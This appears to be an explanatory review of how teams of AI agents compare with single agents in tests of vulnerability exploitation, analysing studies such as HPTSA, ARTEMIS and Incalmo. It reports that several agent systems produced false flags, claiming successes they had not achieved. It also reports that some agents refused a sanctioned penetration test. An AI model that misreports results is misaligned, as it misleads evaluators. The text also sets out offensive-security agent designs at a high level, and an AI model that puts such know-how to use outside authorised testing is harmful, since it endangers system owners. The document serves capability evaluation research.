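# Teams of AI agents and single agents in tests of vulnerability exploitation

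## What single-agent tests measure and what a team of agents adds

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run them, and so do AI developers, security firms and university groups. Officials use the results to judge what attackers could do with a model and how long defenders have to prepare. Most of these tests set one agent to work on one target, but attackers can also run several copies of a model together, with one planning and the others carrying out parts of the plan. Some researchers report that such teams succeed several times as often as a single agent, while others find that a well-built single agent does as well or better.

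### The parts of an evaluation

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and repeatedly passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The evaluator also needs a target isolated from real systems, a way to check whether the attack worked, and a limit on how much the agent may spend.

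*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia put two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, into a simple scaffold with tools for running shell commands and Python scripts. The agent worked inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and had to find a "flag", a string of text in a set format that proves the task is solved. Each task got ten attempts, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

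The check has to be separate from the agent, because agents report successes they have not had. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks). Eight of them produced a false flag on at least one challenge. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) use an ordinary program with no language model to check whether the agents succeeded.

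The token limit also affects the score, more for some models than for others. In the joint exercise, both models achieved nearly all their successes within the first million tokens, and doubling the limit to five million barely improved Model E's results. Newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute's longest tests allow up to 100 million tokens and that performance would probably still improve beyond that. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such a run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, ten attempts would cost about $850 for each team design tested.

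### Three kinds of target

Capture-the-flag tasks come from security competitions. Each is a self-contained puzzle, such as a weak cipher or a small vulnerable program, in which the solver must find a hidden flag. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the joint exercise, has 40 professional-level tasks of this kind. They are cheap to run and easy to score, but He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and warn that tests in this style tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems. There are also fewer and fewer short tasks that the best models fail. AISI's own suite of narrow, self-contained tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens.

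A second group of benchmarks rebuilds real software with a real, known flaw in it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It grades progress in stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. CAISI (2026), working with AISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the top stage on none of the 41, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

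ExploitBench gives the agent the vulnerability and tests whether it can build the exploit. In what researchers call a one-day setting, the agent gets a description of the vulnerability. In a zero-day setting, as these studies use the phrase, the agent gets no description, even if the vulnerability has been public for years. Evaluators also choose between whitebox tests, in which the agent can read the target's source code, and blackbox tests, in which it can only probe the running system from outside. These choices affect how much the agent has to search, and a team can help more when there is more to search.

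Cyber ranges are simulated networks of many machines. "The Last Ones", which AISI and CAISI both use, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to one point in the network and has to work inward. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the most capable models in six or seven. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a benchmark, tests the same kind of work, in which an agent has to chain together finding internal machines, using stolen credentials and moving from host to host. Single tasks don't test that chaining. The Last Ones is still a fairly easy range, with no active defenders and an attack path planted by its builders. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the first models to complete it.

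### How a single agent works, and where it gets stuck

A single agent makes all its decisions from one context, the text containing the model's instructions, its earlier reasoning and the output of every command so far. The agent reads that text, decides on an action and sends a command, whose output is added to the context for the next round. No information is lost between agents because a single agent doesn't have to pass any on.

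A long attack fills up the agent's context because it produces many security scans and web page sources, each of which can run to thousands of lines. Peng and colleagues explain that a detail from the first minutes may matter dozens of steps later, when it is buried among failed commands. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text even when all of it fits in the context. Once it no longer fits, the scaffold has to cut or summarise some of it, and may remove a detail the agent still needs.

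Single agents also struggle to switch from one line of attack to another. Seah and colleagues measured this by counting the runs in which an agent repeated itself. Agents made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's. Consecutive passages of reasoning shared more than 75% of their words in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. Model F had the opposite problem of giving up early in about 40% of its failed runs.

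Both models ran in the same scaffold, so a good part of the difference must come from the models. In a team, another agent might help Model E by stopping it when it loops. Model F would need something to send it back to work when it quits. A model that does neither would gain less from these interventions. Peng and colleagues observe that stronger models have already eased the shortage of context that teams were supposed to solve, so single-agent designs are becoming more common.

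### The main team designs

An agent team is a scaffold in which several model contexts work on the same target. The line between teams and single agents is not always clear. PentestGPT-v2's developers describe it as a single agent, although it has a separate summariser that Peng and colleagues list as its own role. The relevant difference for the comparison is how many contexts make decisions.

The simplest arrangement is independent attempts, also called best-of-N, in which several agents work on the same target without communicating and the evaluator keeps the best result. In the version that David and Gervais built, three identical workers each list suspected vulnerabilities and test their own list. The scaffold then returns the strongest result, preferring one that the verifier has confirmed, and does not combine the workers' findings.

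Peer voting adds a little communication between agents. David and Gervais have three agents examine the target separately, then vote on which type of vulnerability is most likely. The team tests the type with the most votes and, if that fails, the runner-up. It then stops, so a correct idea with too few votes is never tested.

In a hierarchical team, a central planner keeps track of the whole attack, assigns tasks to the other agents and reads their results. The planner usually runs no security tools itself, while each specialist has tools, documents and instructions for one class of vulnerability. A 2024 system with this design was reported to make large gains over single agents in a zero-day setting. Some systems divide the work by phase instead, with one agent for reconnaissance and another for the attack. In principle, the hierarchical design addresses both weaknesses of single agents,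 because the specialist's long command output stays in the specialist's context and the planner can drop a failing line of attack without having spent a hundred steps on it. But the planner's context grows with every report, and Peng and colleagues warn that one false belief there can send the whole team down a "rabbit hole".

Two systems with a central planner can behave very differently. In David and Gervais's system, the planner ranks the suspected vulnerabilities, a specialist tests only the top one, and a validator may re-check a success. If the first guess is wrong, the run ends. A planner that can read a failure report and send out another specialist can continue after a wrong guess, so we can learn little about one design from results on the other.

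Agents can also coordinate by writing what they find into a shared tree or graph, which avoids the details that can be lost each time agents pass summaries along a chain. In the PTFusion system, the planner works from a graph of the machines, open ports and vulnerabilities found so far, with links between them. However, an entry that one agent has hallucinated can mislead every agent that reads it. Single agents can use structured memory too (PentestGPT-v2 keeps an attack tree), so when a team with structured memory beats a single agent, the memory may be the reason.

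| Design | Contexts that take decisions | What passes between agents | Specialisation | Who may order a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One | Nothing | None | The agent itself |
| Independent attempts | Several | Nothing | Usually none | Each agent, for its own work |
| Peer voting | Several | Votes | Usually none | A fixed rule, such as one fallback |
| Central planner with specialists | A planner and its specialists | Tasks and results | By vulnerability class or phase | The planner, if the design allows it |
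| Shared structured memory | Usually several | Entries in a common tree or graph | Optional | Usually a planner that reads the memory |

Real systems mix these designs. David and Gervais also test a hybrid in which two branches each propose and test a candidate, and a planner with specialists can also have a shared graph.

### One attempt or many

All of these teams do more work than a single agent, so it matters how a score counts repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate of one attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Evaluators publish both figures, sometimes side by side. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one suite of attack scenarios, and on another suite reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Reading the second figure as a success rate could make the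 model seem far more reliable than it is.

Suppose one attempt solves a task with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts do not influence one another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent's chance of success on a single attempt, p, is 20%, five attempts give it a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The higher figure comes from the extra attempts and doesn't mean the agent is better at the task.

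The formula holds for one task, or for a set of equally hard tasks. It overestimates the score from repeated attempts when p is the average success rate over a benchmark of mixed difficulty. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Pass@1 is 50%, so the formula predicts a score of 97% after five attempts. But the easy task is almost certain to be solved by then and the hard one has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5), so the average is 70%. After ten attempts, the formula predicts 99.9%, while the correct figure is 83%. The error is always an overestimate because extra attempts are wasted on tasks that the agent would have solved anyway. Calculating pass@k for each task separately and then taking the average avoids this error.

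Repeated attempts help on tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. On InterCode, the easier benchmark in the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Both models failed one task in the exercise in all ten attempts, apparently because the test machine could not download a file that the agent needed. If so, more attempts would not have helped there.

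Independence also depends on the set-up. Evaluators have to reset the target between attempts and keep the agents from seeing each other's work. Agents that share a memory or take instructions from one planner are not independent by design, because their developers hope the second agent will do better if it knows what the first one tried. The second agent could also do worse if it accepts a mistaken conclusion from the first.

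### What a single-agent score describes

A score measures a model and its scaffold together, under a given budget. Peng and colleagues ran the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, in all 13 of their systems, and on the same challenges one system scored 42 and another 83. Smaller changes can matter much less. When Seah and colleagues reworded the agent's instructions or removed one of its tools, they found no statistically significant effect on success. However, they varied only a simple single agent and did not test either model working with another agent.

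AISI writes that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold lower success rates and understate what models can do with more tokens and stronger scaffolds. It keeps both for its trend measurements because they make models comparable over time, and because without the cap the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. These limits are sensible for tracking progress, but an official deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an estimate of the most that a capable attacker could get out of it. Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to bring out that best performance, and building a team of agents is one way to do it. The dispute is over how well a single agent's score indicates what the same model could do in a team.

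## The case that single-agent scores understate: the planner-and-specialist experiment

The argument that a single agent's score understates what a team can do rests largely on HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents), the system mentioned above. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign first posted their results in June 2024 and published the final version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues report that the team exploited web vulnerabilities at up to 4.3 times the rate of a single agent running the same model. That model was a GPT-4 version from January 2024, so the absolute scores don't show what current models can do, but the result still matters for what it implies about design.

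### The agent that the team had to beat

HPTSA grew out of a single agent's failure to exploit most vulnerabilities without a description of them. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) described the agent, which was built from 91 lines of code. It ran GPT-4 in a simple loop with a web browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. It had no separate planning module and could not launch other agents. The researchers tried it on 15 real vulnerabilities, nearly all from the CVE database, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 at least once in five attempts when given the catalogue's description of the flaw, but only one without it.

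Without a description of the vulnerability, the agent still identified the right one in five of 15 tasks, but it could exploit only one of those five. It also took slightly fewer actions than it did with a description (21.3 on average against 24.3), although it had far more to explore. Fang and colleagues suspected that the agent was running out of context. They also saw it try variations on one type of attack without going back to try another type. They suggested that a planner and subagents might help.

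HPTSA tests that suggestion. Several of the same researchers built it, and they used the earlier single agent as the baseline.

### How the team works

The planner explores the website and decides which pages to attack and what kinds of flaw to look for. It sends instructions to a team manager, which chooses the specialists and reads the record of what each one did.

There are six of these expert agents. Four cover one class of web vulnerability each:

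- cross-site scripting, in which a site delivers an attacker's script to other users
- SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command
- cross-site request forgery, in which a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user did not intend
- server-side template injection, in which the server runs an attacker's input while building a page

A fifth expert operates ZAP, a web vulnerability scanner, and the sixth is a generic web-hacking agent. All six have a browser, a terminal and file tools, and the SQL injection expert also has sqlmap, a program that automates tests for that flaw. The researchers collected public documents for the agents to consult. Their appendix lists four each for cross-site scripting, SQL injection and request forgery, two for template injection, and one book for the generic agent. The researchers removed images, styling and other irrelevant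 code from each web page before the agents read it, because page code made up the vast majority of the tokens.

The manager can act on earlier results by rerunning a specialist with more detailed instructions or switching to a different one. Zhu and colleagues describe one attempt against a content management system with two known flaws. The cross-site scripting specialist ran first. It logged in and listed ideas on its first run, found a scripting flaw other than the catalogued one on its second, and exploited the catalogued flaw on its third. Three runs of the SQL injection specialist then achieved nothing, but they drew attention to the site's administration area. The manager gave the request-forgery specialist a narrower task there, and it exploited the other known flaw on its first run. Two more runs followed, so what counted as one attempt by the team included nine specialist runs.

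Fang and colleagues had already used the request-forgery flaw in this example to illustrate the single agent's failure to change course. The run demonstrates the intended mechanism well, but the researchers had studied this target before they built the team. Four of the 14 tasks in the HPTSA benchmark also appear in the earlier set of 15.

### The benchmark and what "zero-day" means in it

The benchmark contains 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software. They were published between February and May 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested. Half are medium severity and the rest are high or critical. The researchers reproduced each flaw in a sandbox and exploited it by hand to confirm that the task was possible. Each system had five attempts at each task, and the researchers read the agents' traces to decide which attempts had succeeded.

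Judging by their descriptions, nine of the 14 flaws are of a type that one of the team's specialists handles. The other five involve less standard problems, such as faulty permissions or leaked information, and would go to the generic agent. The specialists would presumably have less to do on a target where most flaws were like those five.

Every flaw in the benchmark already had a CVE number, so "zero-day" in the paper's title refers only to what the agents were told. Within weeks, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nonetheless describes the targets as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

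Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, objects to the label for a different reason, writing that the agents received the official description of each flaw in their prompts. That would make the comparison with a single agent that lacked the description worthless, but Zhu and colleagues report that the upper-bound agent had the description and the team did not. They did add necessary information to the prompts for each task, such as a user account to log in with, and they do not say whether the single agent got the same help.

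### Results

With GPT-4, the team scored 42% on pass@5 and 18% on pass@1, which were 2.0 and 4.3 times the scores of the single agent without a description. As an upper bound, the researchers also ran the single agent with the description and the vulnerable addresses on the site, and its pass@5 was 1.8 times the team's. The open-source security tools ZAP and Metasploit scored 0%, as did MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, so dividing the work among several agents was not enough to produce the gain.

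Zhu and colleagues state the single agent's scores as ratios and bars in a chart, but the ratios are precise enough to work backwards from. They imply about 21% on pass@5 and 4% on pass@1. With 14 tasks and 70 runs, very few whole numbers fit. Six tasks and 13 runs for the team, against three tasks and three runs for the single agent, reproduce both published ratios. The counts in the table below are derived in this way and do not appear in the paper. (Six of 14 is 42.9% and 13 of 70 is 18.6%, so the published percentages seem to be rounded down.)

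| System, with GPT-4 unless stated | Published result | Tasks solved, of 14 (derived) | Successful runs, of 70 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | 42% pass@5, 18% pass@1 | 6 | 13 |
| Single agent, no description | Pass@5 2.0 times lower, pass@1 4.3 times lower | 3 | 3 |
| Single agent with description | Pass@5 1.8 times higher | 11 | Not derivable from the text |
| HPTSA with one generic agent instead of specialists | Pass@5 50% lower, pass@1 2.1 times lower | 3 | About 6 |
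| HPTSA without documents | Pass@5 20% lower, pass@1 2.1 times lower | About 5 | About 6 |
| Specialists chosen at random, no hierarchy | Pass@5 6 times lower, pass@1 13 times lower | 1 | 1 |
| HPTSA with o3 | 36% pass@5, 16% pass@1 | 5 | 11 |

On these counts, the single agent solved three tasks, each once in five tries. The team solved six, each about twice in five tries. The headline ratio of 4.3 therefore combines two gains of similar size. The team solved twice as many tasks and was about twice as reliable on those it solved.

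The single agent solved about as much in five attempts as the team did in one (21% against 19%), so an evaluator who had only the single agent could have matched one team run by running it five times. With five attempts each, the team still solved 2.0 times as much. That ratio is a better guide to how much more the team could eventually do than the 4.3 for one attempt each, which compares one pass by a single agent with a team run that may contain nine passes by specialists.

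Even that smaller gap could be luck. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a difference at least as large as six tasks against three out of 14 would be about 0.4 by Fisher's exact test. A paired test would suit the data better because both systems attempted the same tasks, but it requires task-by-task results. Even if the team solved all three of the single agent's tasks and three more, the paired test would give a probability of 0.25.

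The difference in successful runs is harder to dismiss. The team succeeded in 13 of 70 runs and the single agent in 3 of 70. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.015. But the five runs against each website are not really independent, because a site that suits the team will suit it all five times. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the team was more reliable on these 14 sites, but weak evidence that it would solve more tasks on a new set.

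### How the first version differs

The June 2024 version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, reported a better result for the team. Its text refers to 15 vulnerabilities, although its tables list 14. It reports a pass@5 of 53% for the team, which is 2.7 times the single agent's and within 1.4 times that of the agent with the description. Out of 15 vulnerabilities, those ratios imply that the team exploited eight, the single agent three and the agent with the description 11. In the published version, the two single-agent counts are the same, but the team's is six.

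The first version is also inconsistent about pass@1, which is 33.3% in the results and 18% in the cost analysis. It reports that the team did 4.5 times better than the single agent on that measure, so the single agent's rate would be about 7% or 4%, depending on which figure is used. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the changes between versions. Worse tools can't have caused the drop from 53% to 42%, since sqlmap appears only in the later version. The drop amounts to two tasks, which shows how much one or two websites can change a score on a benchmark of this size. Henke, for example, still cites the older figure.

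### The authors' best evidence is the ablations

Ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed, showed that HPTSA's advantage depended heavily on which agents ran and who chose them, not only on how many ran. When the researchers removed the hierarchy and called specialists at random, one run in 70 succeeded, fewer than for the plain single agent. When they kept the planner and manager but replaced the specialists with one generic agent, the team solved three tasks, no more than the single agent. Without the documents, the team solved only about one fewer task, but the number of successful runs halved.

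These results suggest that the planner and the specialists depend on each other. A planner gains little without specialists to send, and specialists are of little use if they are sent to the wrong page to look for the wrong flaw. The nine-run example, MetaGPT's score of zero, and the failures Fang and colleagues had already seen in the single agent all fit this account. On this reading, GPT-4 had enough knowledge to exploit six of the 14 flaws, but a test of the simple agent alone would have put that number at three.

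The ablations are less clean than they look, however. Choosing at random is a harsh test, because most of the six experts will be wrong for any given flaw. A more informative control would run every specialist once, in a fixed order. That would keep the specialists and the documents and take away only the planner's judgement, and it might do nearly as well. Nor do Zhu and colleagues say whether the random version made as many specialist runs as the full team. (David and Gervais have since compared team designs over 600 runs, which tests the value of coordination more directly.)

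In the full system, the generic agent has one book, while the specialists have 14 documents between them, and the SQL injection and ZAP experts have tools of their own. The version without specialists may therefore have lost most of the documents and the best tools as well as the division of labour, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

### Was the single agent a fair opponent?

The single agent was much less well equipped than the team. Fang and colleagues list its tools in some detail, but they don't mention sqlmap, ZAP or any documents about classes of attack. An agent with a terminal might have installed sqlmap and ZAP itself. The single agent also had no manager to restart it with better instructions when it took the wrong approach. Zhu and colleagues say they ran this agent without the vulnerability description, and they mention no upgrades to match the team.

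How web pages were processed may matter just as much. The original single agent read about 347,000 input tokens per run, mostly full web pages and terminal logs. HPTSA's agents read pages with the clutter removed. If the baseline still read the full pages, part of the team's advantage came from a text filter that any single agent could use. The filter also eases the shortage of context space that the team's structure was meant to solve.

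The same group had built a better-equipped single agent two months before the one-day agent. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 six documents on web attacks and detailed instructions, but did not tell it which flaw to look for. It hacked 11 of 15 sandboxed websites within five attempts (a pass@5 of 73%) and succeeded in 42.7% of individual runs. Without the documents and detailed instructions, its pass@5 fell to 13%, which shows how much a single agent's score can depend on them. The 73% isn't comparable with HPTSA's 42%, because the practice sites were set up for the test and were easier than real software.

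That agent could sometimes abandon a failed attack and try another, and the researchers proposed giving it a list of attacks to work through when it did not. A checklist is far simpler than a planner, a manager and six experts. The natural comparison for HPTSA would have been a single agent with the same documents, sqlmap, filtered pages and a checklist, but the experiment did not include one.

The cost comparison favours the team. An average HPTSA run cost $4.39, or $24.40 per successful exploit at an 18% success rate. The researchers put the cost of a human expert at $75, assuming an hour and a half of work. They give no cost for the single agent without a description of the vulnerability, but with one it cost $3.52 a run on the earlier benchmark. If it cost about the same without one, a 4% success rate would mean roughly $82 per success, more than three times the team's figure.

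So at these prices, repeating the single agent would have been a poor substitute for the team. But the page filter probably accounts for a good part of the difference. At GPT-4's price of $10 per million input tokens, $4.39 buys at most 439,000 tokens, or under 50,000 for each of nine specialists. That is about a seventh of what the earlier single agent read in one run, and the specialists could hardly have stayed within it while reading full pages. The same filter would also have made a single agent cheaper, and perhaps better.

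### What the team could not find

Zhu and colleagues describe two of the eight tasks that the team of agents never solved. In one, a ticket-reservation system, the flaw is at an address that appears nowhere on the website or in the public documentation. In the other, the agents had to reach an administration page by a route that is hard to discover and has no visible input fields. A planner can only send specialists to places it knows about, so better specialists or more retries don't help if no agent reaches the right page. A single agent making repeated attempts would have the same problem.

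The agent with the description did not have this problem, because the researchers told it which addresses were vulnerable. By the derived counts it solved 11 tasks, so GPT-4 could exploit at least five of the flaws that defeated the team once it knew what and where they were. Knowing the flaw and its location let the single agent solve eight more tasks (11 instead of three), while organising agents into a team added three. The researchers suggest searching more systematically for hidden addresses, which a single agent could also do with the right tools. In a whitebox test much of this difficulty should disappear, and some of the team's advantage in searching might disappear too.

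Changing the model did not help either. Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, solved no tasks in the same framework. They often repeated the same wrong approach, and Llama refused 31% of the time. o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, solved one task fewer than GPT-4. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands straight from the documents without adapting them to the website. Those documents had doubled GPT-4's rate of successful runs, so the framework seems to have suited the model it was built around. Zhu and colleagues do not report how o3 performed as a single agent, so it is unclear whether the team still had an advantage with the newer model.

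### The group's own retest

Many of the same researchers tested the team again a year later. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 critical web vulnerabilities and ran three systems on them with GPT-4o, a newer model, allowing 30 rounds of action per task. The first system was the team, with sqlmap added to its SQL injection expert, as the published HPTSA paper also describes. The second was the simple agent that comes with Cybench. The third was AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that summarises each result, criticises its own reasoning and plans the next step.

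The exact scores are uncertain. The introduction gives 13% as the team's best result when given a description of the flaw, while the results section gives 25% as the best of any system in that setting. The original grader was also faulty. For one kind of SQL injection, it accepted a command's appearance in the database log as proof that the command had run. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the benchmark, an audit found that this could inflate scores by 32.5%. If the fault favoured one system, it was probably the team, which relied heavily on SQL injection. Reading data out of a database made up 68% of its successes in the zero-day setting, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to sqlmap.

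The team again did far better than the simple agent, a bare loop of actions and observations, this time on a larger benchmark than in the HPTSA experiment. But AutoGPT, a single agent that planned and checked its own work, had the highest success rate over five attempts. It cost $0.80 to $1.00 per task, against $1.70 for the team. Some of the team's extra cost came from failed attempts. In one successful run, sqlmap located a flaw, but the supervisor then told the specialist to continue without the tool, and 12 attempts failed before the specialist went back to it.

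## Further evidence for teams: live networks, simulated enterprises and web audits

Agent teams have since done well on bigger and more realistic targets than the 14 web applications in the HPTSA experiment. A system called ARTEMIS beat nine of ten human professionals on a live university network. Incalmo broke into 37 of 40 simulated company networks, while the best single agent broke into three. MAPTA found 19 flaws in popular web applications, and D-CIPHER set records on capture-the-flag benchmarks. However, most of these experiments compare whole systems that differ in many ways. Only D-CIPHER's developers removed the planner while keeping the model and tools the same, and they found that the planner gave a modest gain.

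### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in the same networks, those of the computer science department at a large research university. The networks contained about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Real users depended on them, so a researcher watched every agent session and could stop it. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

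ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps notes and a task list, and starts a sub-agent whenever a scan finds something worth investigating. A separate module writes task-specific instructions for each sub-agent, so the system creates specialists as needed, whereas HPTSA had a fixed set of six. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, with an average of just under three. A triage module tries to reproduce each finding before the system submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the progress, clears the context and starts a new session. This kept ARTEMIS working for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten.

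Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one of which used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. This mixed-model version scored 95.2, behind only the best professional, who scored 111.4.

| Agent | Model | Valid findings | Score |
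|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixed | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, the simple agent from Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | None (refused) | – |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | None (refused) | – |
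| Incalmo | GPT-5 | None (stalled early) | – |

Three of the six existing agents found nothing, for reasons that have little to do with whether they were teams. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although the same models did not refuse it when run in ARTEMIS. Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid set of tasks. They also class MAPTA and Incalmo as multi-agent systems, so ARTEMIS was partly being compared with other teams.

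ARTEMIS's second place is hard to attribute to teamwork because no single agent used the same mix of models. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to stronger models. They may be right, but the gap was 42 points, while CyAgent scored only 4.2 points more with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5. Rotating the supervisor may have helped, since a new model can suggest new places to look. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because each version ran only once.

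A closer comparison is between ARTEMIS and Codex, both running GPT-5. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so this is close to a test of one Codex agent against a supervised group of them. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and Codex scored 38.6. ARTEMIS led slightly on severity (29 points to 26) and by more on technical difficulty (24.2 to 12.6).

However, that lead is weak evidence that the team was better, because it depends on counting two similar findings separately. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had six valid findings, two of which were default administrator passwords on server-management controllers of the same make. Each earned 14 points. If they had counted as one finding, ARTEMIS would have scored 39.2, about the same as Codex. Lin and colleagues also gave the professionals separate credit for similar flaws on related devices, so ARTEMIS got no special treatment.

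ARTEMIS also worked for much longer, with ten scored hours, while Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. A simple script could have restarted Codex with a summary of its progress, much as ARTEMIS restarts its supervisor, but the experiment had no such control. Lin and colleagues leave tests that vary the architecture to future work. The triage module doesn't seem to have helped the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS much, as 45% of its submissions were invalid or duplicates, compared with 43% for Codex.

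The experiment illustrates one plausible advantage of a team, the ability to follow several leads at once. One of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS would immediately have sent a sub-agent. This ability should matter more on a network of thousands of machines than on a single target. On Cybench, where each task is self-contained, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent 45.9%, consistent with 18 and 17 tasks out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

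ARTEMIS had more trouble finding the right place to look than exploiting what it found. The researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength about four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and the agent had missed. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint. With little more than the host's name, it usually submitted a less serious flaw and moved on. More sub-agents would help with this only if the supervisor sent them back to hosts where it already had a finding.

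### Incalmo: a team, or one model with better tools?

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain, in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, some modelled on real breaches, and first tested existing systems on ten of them. The best was a single agent that typed its own shell commands, following instructions that an expert at an AI company helped write. In the full comparison, this agent and Incalmo both ran Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. An attempt succeeded if it reached at least one critical host or dataset.

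Incalmo succeeded at least once on 37 networks and the shell agent on three, a gap that chance can't explain. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, which the shell agent did on none. But Incalmo captured every critical asset on only nine networks. In some runs the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have queried the system for further routes.

The shell agent had to choose each step and write the exact commands to carry it out. When the researchers analysed its logs with three different models, between 47% and 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out many of the relevant ones incorrectly. In Incalmo, the model instead chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Ordinary programs called task agents turn each choice into commands, drawing on a library of known exploits. Other software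 records what the system has learned about the network, works out possible routes through it and maintains control of the machines already reached. The model can query this record, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its context.

Whether Incalmo is a team depends on the definition of an agent. He and colleagues list it as a multi-agent system with "specialist executor agents". Peng and colleagues define an agent as a language model with its own context window and the authority to make decisions. By that definition, Incalmo is a single agent with an abstraction layer between the model and the commands, and they leave it out of their tables of multi-agent roles. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the results from the same 37 networks as evidence. The single-agent reading fits the experiment better, since the task agents in the winning version contain no language model and only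 one context makes decisions.

Singer and colleagues' ablations also support that reading. They replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, including working exploits, and still let the model query the network records and possible routes. None of the ten models they tested succeeded on any of the ten networks with these smaller actions, whereas each succeeded on six to nine with the high-level tasks. Both versions had one model making the decisions, so the gain came from how the model gave its orders. When the models had the high-level tasks but no access to the records and routes, each succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

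The researchers then replaced the programs with language-model agents, making the system closer to a real team. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the planner and in all five task agents, the system succeeded on none of three networks. When they replaced only one program at a time, some versions succeeded on all three, including the one that used a model to move between machines. They limited each model-based task agent to ten interactions per task, which may have been too few. But at least with these models, a planner directing other models did worse than a planner directing reliable programs.

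Incalmo's advantage may also be narrow. The same researchers built the system and the networks, and the design covers only known vulnerabilities. The three networks that it never broke into needed scans from both inside and outside, and the planner didn't seem to account for the two giving different results. Its failure to find anything on the university network also suggests that a fixed set of tasks can limit a model when those tasks don't suit the target.

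### MAPTA's benchmark score came from a single agent

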